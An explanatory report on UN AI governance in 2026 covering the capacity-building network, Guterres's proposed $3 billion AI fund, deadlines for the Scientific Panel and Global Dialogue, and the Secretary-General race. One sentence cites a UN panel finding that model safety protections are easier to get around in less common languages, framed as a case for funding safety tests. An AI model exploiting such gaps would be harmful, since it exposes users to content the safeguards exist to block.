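More than 20 member states had nominated centres to the global network for AI capacity-building, which held its founding ceremony in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Fudan University in Shanghai reported that the network had members from 19 countries and organisations. Signatories of its cooperation framework at the ceremony included centres from Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Senegal, as well as the African Union.

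The network's members plan to write training courses together, widen access to open computing and open data, and exchange researchers. The account includes no budget or targets. The network can start without much UN money because its members are existing institutions, which presumably have their own funding. That also makes the network one of the more durable parts of Guterres's AI work, since a university institute in Shanghai or Dakar can stay open after he leaves office.

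The members with the most money and staff can set the network's agenda. Fudan hosts the Chinese member, an AI governance centre that opened in July 2025 with support from the city of Shanghai. The centre says it took the lead in planning the network's interim secretariat and drafting its detailed rules, although centres in Senegal and India jointly led the preparations. Neither the United States nor Britain is among the signatories that Fudan names. If they and other rich countries stay out, poorer members may learn mainly from Chinese courses and build on Chinese models. A country with no better offer could still benefit, but American support for the network would become even less likely.

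### The Global Fund for AI

The Advisory Body had recommended a fund in 2024, and states asked Guterres in the Compact for voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building. He responded in July 2025 with a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the Compact, marks this step as completed, but the report does not require any state to pay.

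In the report he sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A tier 0 country typically has unreliable electricity and internet, few experts, little usable data and no working national plan. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would mainly help tier 0 countries reach tier 1, where they can run small pilot projects in fields such as health and farming. To get there, they need a basic level of skills, computing power, data and ready-made models, as well as a national strategy and international partners.

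Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of countries to that point in two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026 he called for $3 billion, the top of that range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). UN India reported that he described this as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true only of the very few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion.

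#### Where the money would come from

Grants from governments and foundations would be the core of the fund. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources:

- **A share of technology sales.** Large platforms would volunteer between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one.
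- **Bonds.** Donor countries would make binding pledges over many years, and investors would provide the cash at once in return for those future payments. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds.
- **Debt relief.** A creditor would cancel part of a poor country's debt if the country invested an equivalent amount in AI.
- **Development banks.** They would lend alongside the fund's grants.

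Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That averages about $130 million a year, and at that rate an AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach $3 billion. The comparison also favors his proposal, because the ticket charge is a tax in France, for example, while technology companies would be free to refuse to contribute. A company that refused would gain as much from new customers in poor countries as rivals that paid.

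The bonds are more promising for raising a large sum quickly, but they are less suited to buying AI chips than vaccines. A vaccine can protect a child for years, while chips become outdated within a few years and donors could still be paying for them long afterwards. Bonds would make more sense for power lines, buildings and university departments. The drawback of debt relief is that a government might have preferred to spend the savings on clinics.

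#### The fund beside private investment

Guterres said in Geneva in July 2026 that private investment in AI infrastructure had "approached half a trillion dollars" the previous year, according to the United Nations. The comparison below uses $500 billion for that figure.

| | Fund of $1 billion | Fund of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one year's private investment | 1 ÷ 500 = 0.2% | 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% |
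| Time private investors take to spend as much | About 18 hours | About 53 hours |
| Yearly spending if the fund lasts four years | $250 million, or 0.05% | $750 million, or 0.15% |
| Average for each of 92 vulnerable countries | About $11 million | About $33 million |

The 92 countries in the last row are the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. According to the report, they will probably make up most of the lower tiers. The fund would start with only some of them, so each country in that first group would get more than the average.

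Guterres called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison, and the fund would not change that. But the two sums buy different things, so the percentages make the situation look more hopeless than it is. Private investors are mostly building huge data centres for frontier AI. A country with $33 million could not train a frontier model, but it could pay for a modest computing centre, several years of training for officials and engineers, and datasets in local languages.

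The Scientific Panel's second brief, published in November 2026, supports this kind of spending. The panel found that AI built for specific tasks has already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture, and that countries don't need to develop frontier models to gain from AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It also found that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some less common languages. Paying native speakers to write tests would therefore improve safety as well as access.

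#### Whether another fund is needed

Other donors have announced much larger sums. In 2025 an African AI summit resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects. Guterres wrote in his report that several announcements did not identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements. This is a fair case for filling gaps, but his criticism about funding sources also applies to his own fund, which has a target but no confirmed money.

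The fund's proposed governance is sensible. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of recipient countries would sit on a steering committee, independent experts would assess projects, and the fund would close once it had met its goals. Guterres also suggested paying some grants only when a country reaches agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That protects donors, but countries with few engineers and frequent power cuts are the most likely to miss their targets and lose money meant for countries like them.

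As of early December 2026, neither the recommendations for the fund that Guterres promised in Geneva nor any pledge to it appears to be public. He has little time left to seek pledges himself, and his successor would have to decide whether to spend political effort on someone else's idea.

### The dates already fixed

| Date | What is due | What happens without a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| End of each December | The UN's budget for the following year | The technology office loses its authority to spend regular-budget money |
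| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue, in New York | States have scheduled no later session, so the Dialogue would stop |
| Session opening in September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | States miss the main planned occasion to extend or change the Panel and the Dialogue |
| September 2028 | Leaders meet to review the whole Pact for the Future | The Pact stays in force, but states lose a chance to repair what the 2027 review left out |
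| 11 February 2029 | The terms of all 40 Panel members end | The Panel would have no members |

The Dialogue is more vulnerable than the Panel because its mandate may end with its New York meeting, months before the Compact review. If states let it lapse, the Panel would lose the meeting for which it writes its yearly report. The Panel could still update the General Assembly, but it would no longer have two days with ministers who had come to talk about AI.

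All the Panel's members, including both co-chairs, leave on the same day. Filling the seats took about four and a half months the first time, so the next Secretary-General would have to issue a new call by about September 2028 to avoid a gap. States could also use the 2027 review to stagger the terms, so that some experienced members stay on when others leave.

The table omits Guterres's target of November 2027 for a risk management framework because states have not adopted it, and nothing lapses if they miss the deadline.

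### The search for the next Secretary-General

To get the Security Council's recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council tests support in secret straw polls, where members can "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate or give no opinion. It held its tenth on 30 November 2026, and again no candidate met both conditions, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the leaked results for the four leading candidates.

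| Candidate | Current role | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | Head of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | Diplomat and former UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

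Grynspan has more than the nine votes she needs, but two permanent members oppose her, as they did in the previous poll on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Nusseibeh entered the race late and is one vote short of nine, but the number of permanent members against her fell from three to one between the two polls. Goldberg's *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026) described the race as still wide open after the 20 November poll. It could also attract new candidates.

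Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter doesn't cover this situation. Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could act as a caretaker while the Security Council keeps looking. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said all 15 members wanted a decision in 2026 but that the Council might have to make contingency plans.

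The candidates' jobs give some idea of the experience they would bring to AI, but not of what they would do in office. Grynspan's UNCTAD devoted its 2025 technology report to making AI work for developing countries, and it supports a UN working group on data governance that grew out of the Compact. That experience is relevant to the capacity network and the fund. Grossi runs the agency that Guterres once suggested as a model for AI, so he knows what inspectors can achieve and how governments obstruct them. Nusseibeh's country has invested heavily in AI, which might help her raise money but could also make her look less neutral. All of them currently need votes from both Washington and Beijing, so they have good reason to avoid detailed promises about overseeing AI companies.

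A few months under a caretaker would probably not disrupt the Dialogue in May, since the two ambassadors who co-chair it and the joint secretariat can prepare it. The Panel can also keep working. The fund and the framework would be affected more, because both depend on someone with enough standing to ask presidents directly for money or support.

Khalilur Rahman, a former foreign minister of Bangladesh who is president of the General Assembly until September 2027, could do some of this. One of his six priorities is "innovation with inclusion", which covers digital governance, AI and protecting the next generation, according to UN News' *‘This is not 1945’*. His one-year term includes the New York Dialogue but ends when the session that will review the Compact begins.
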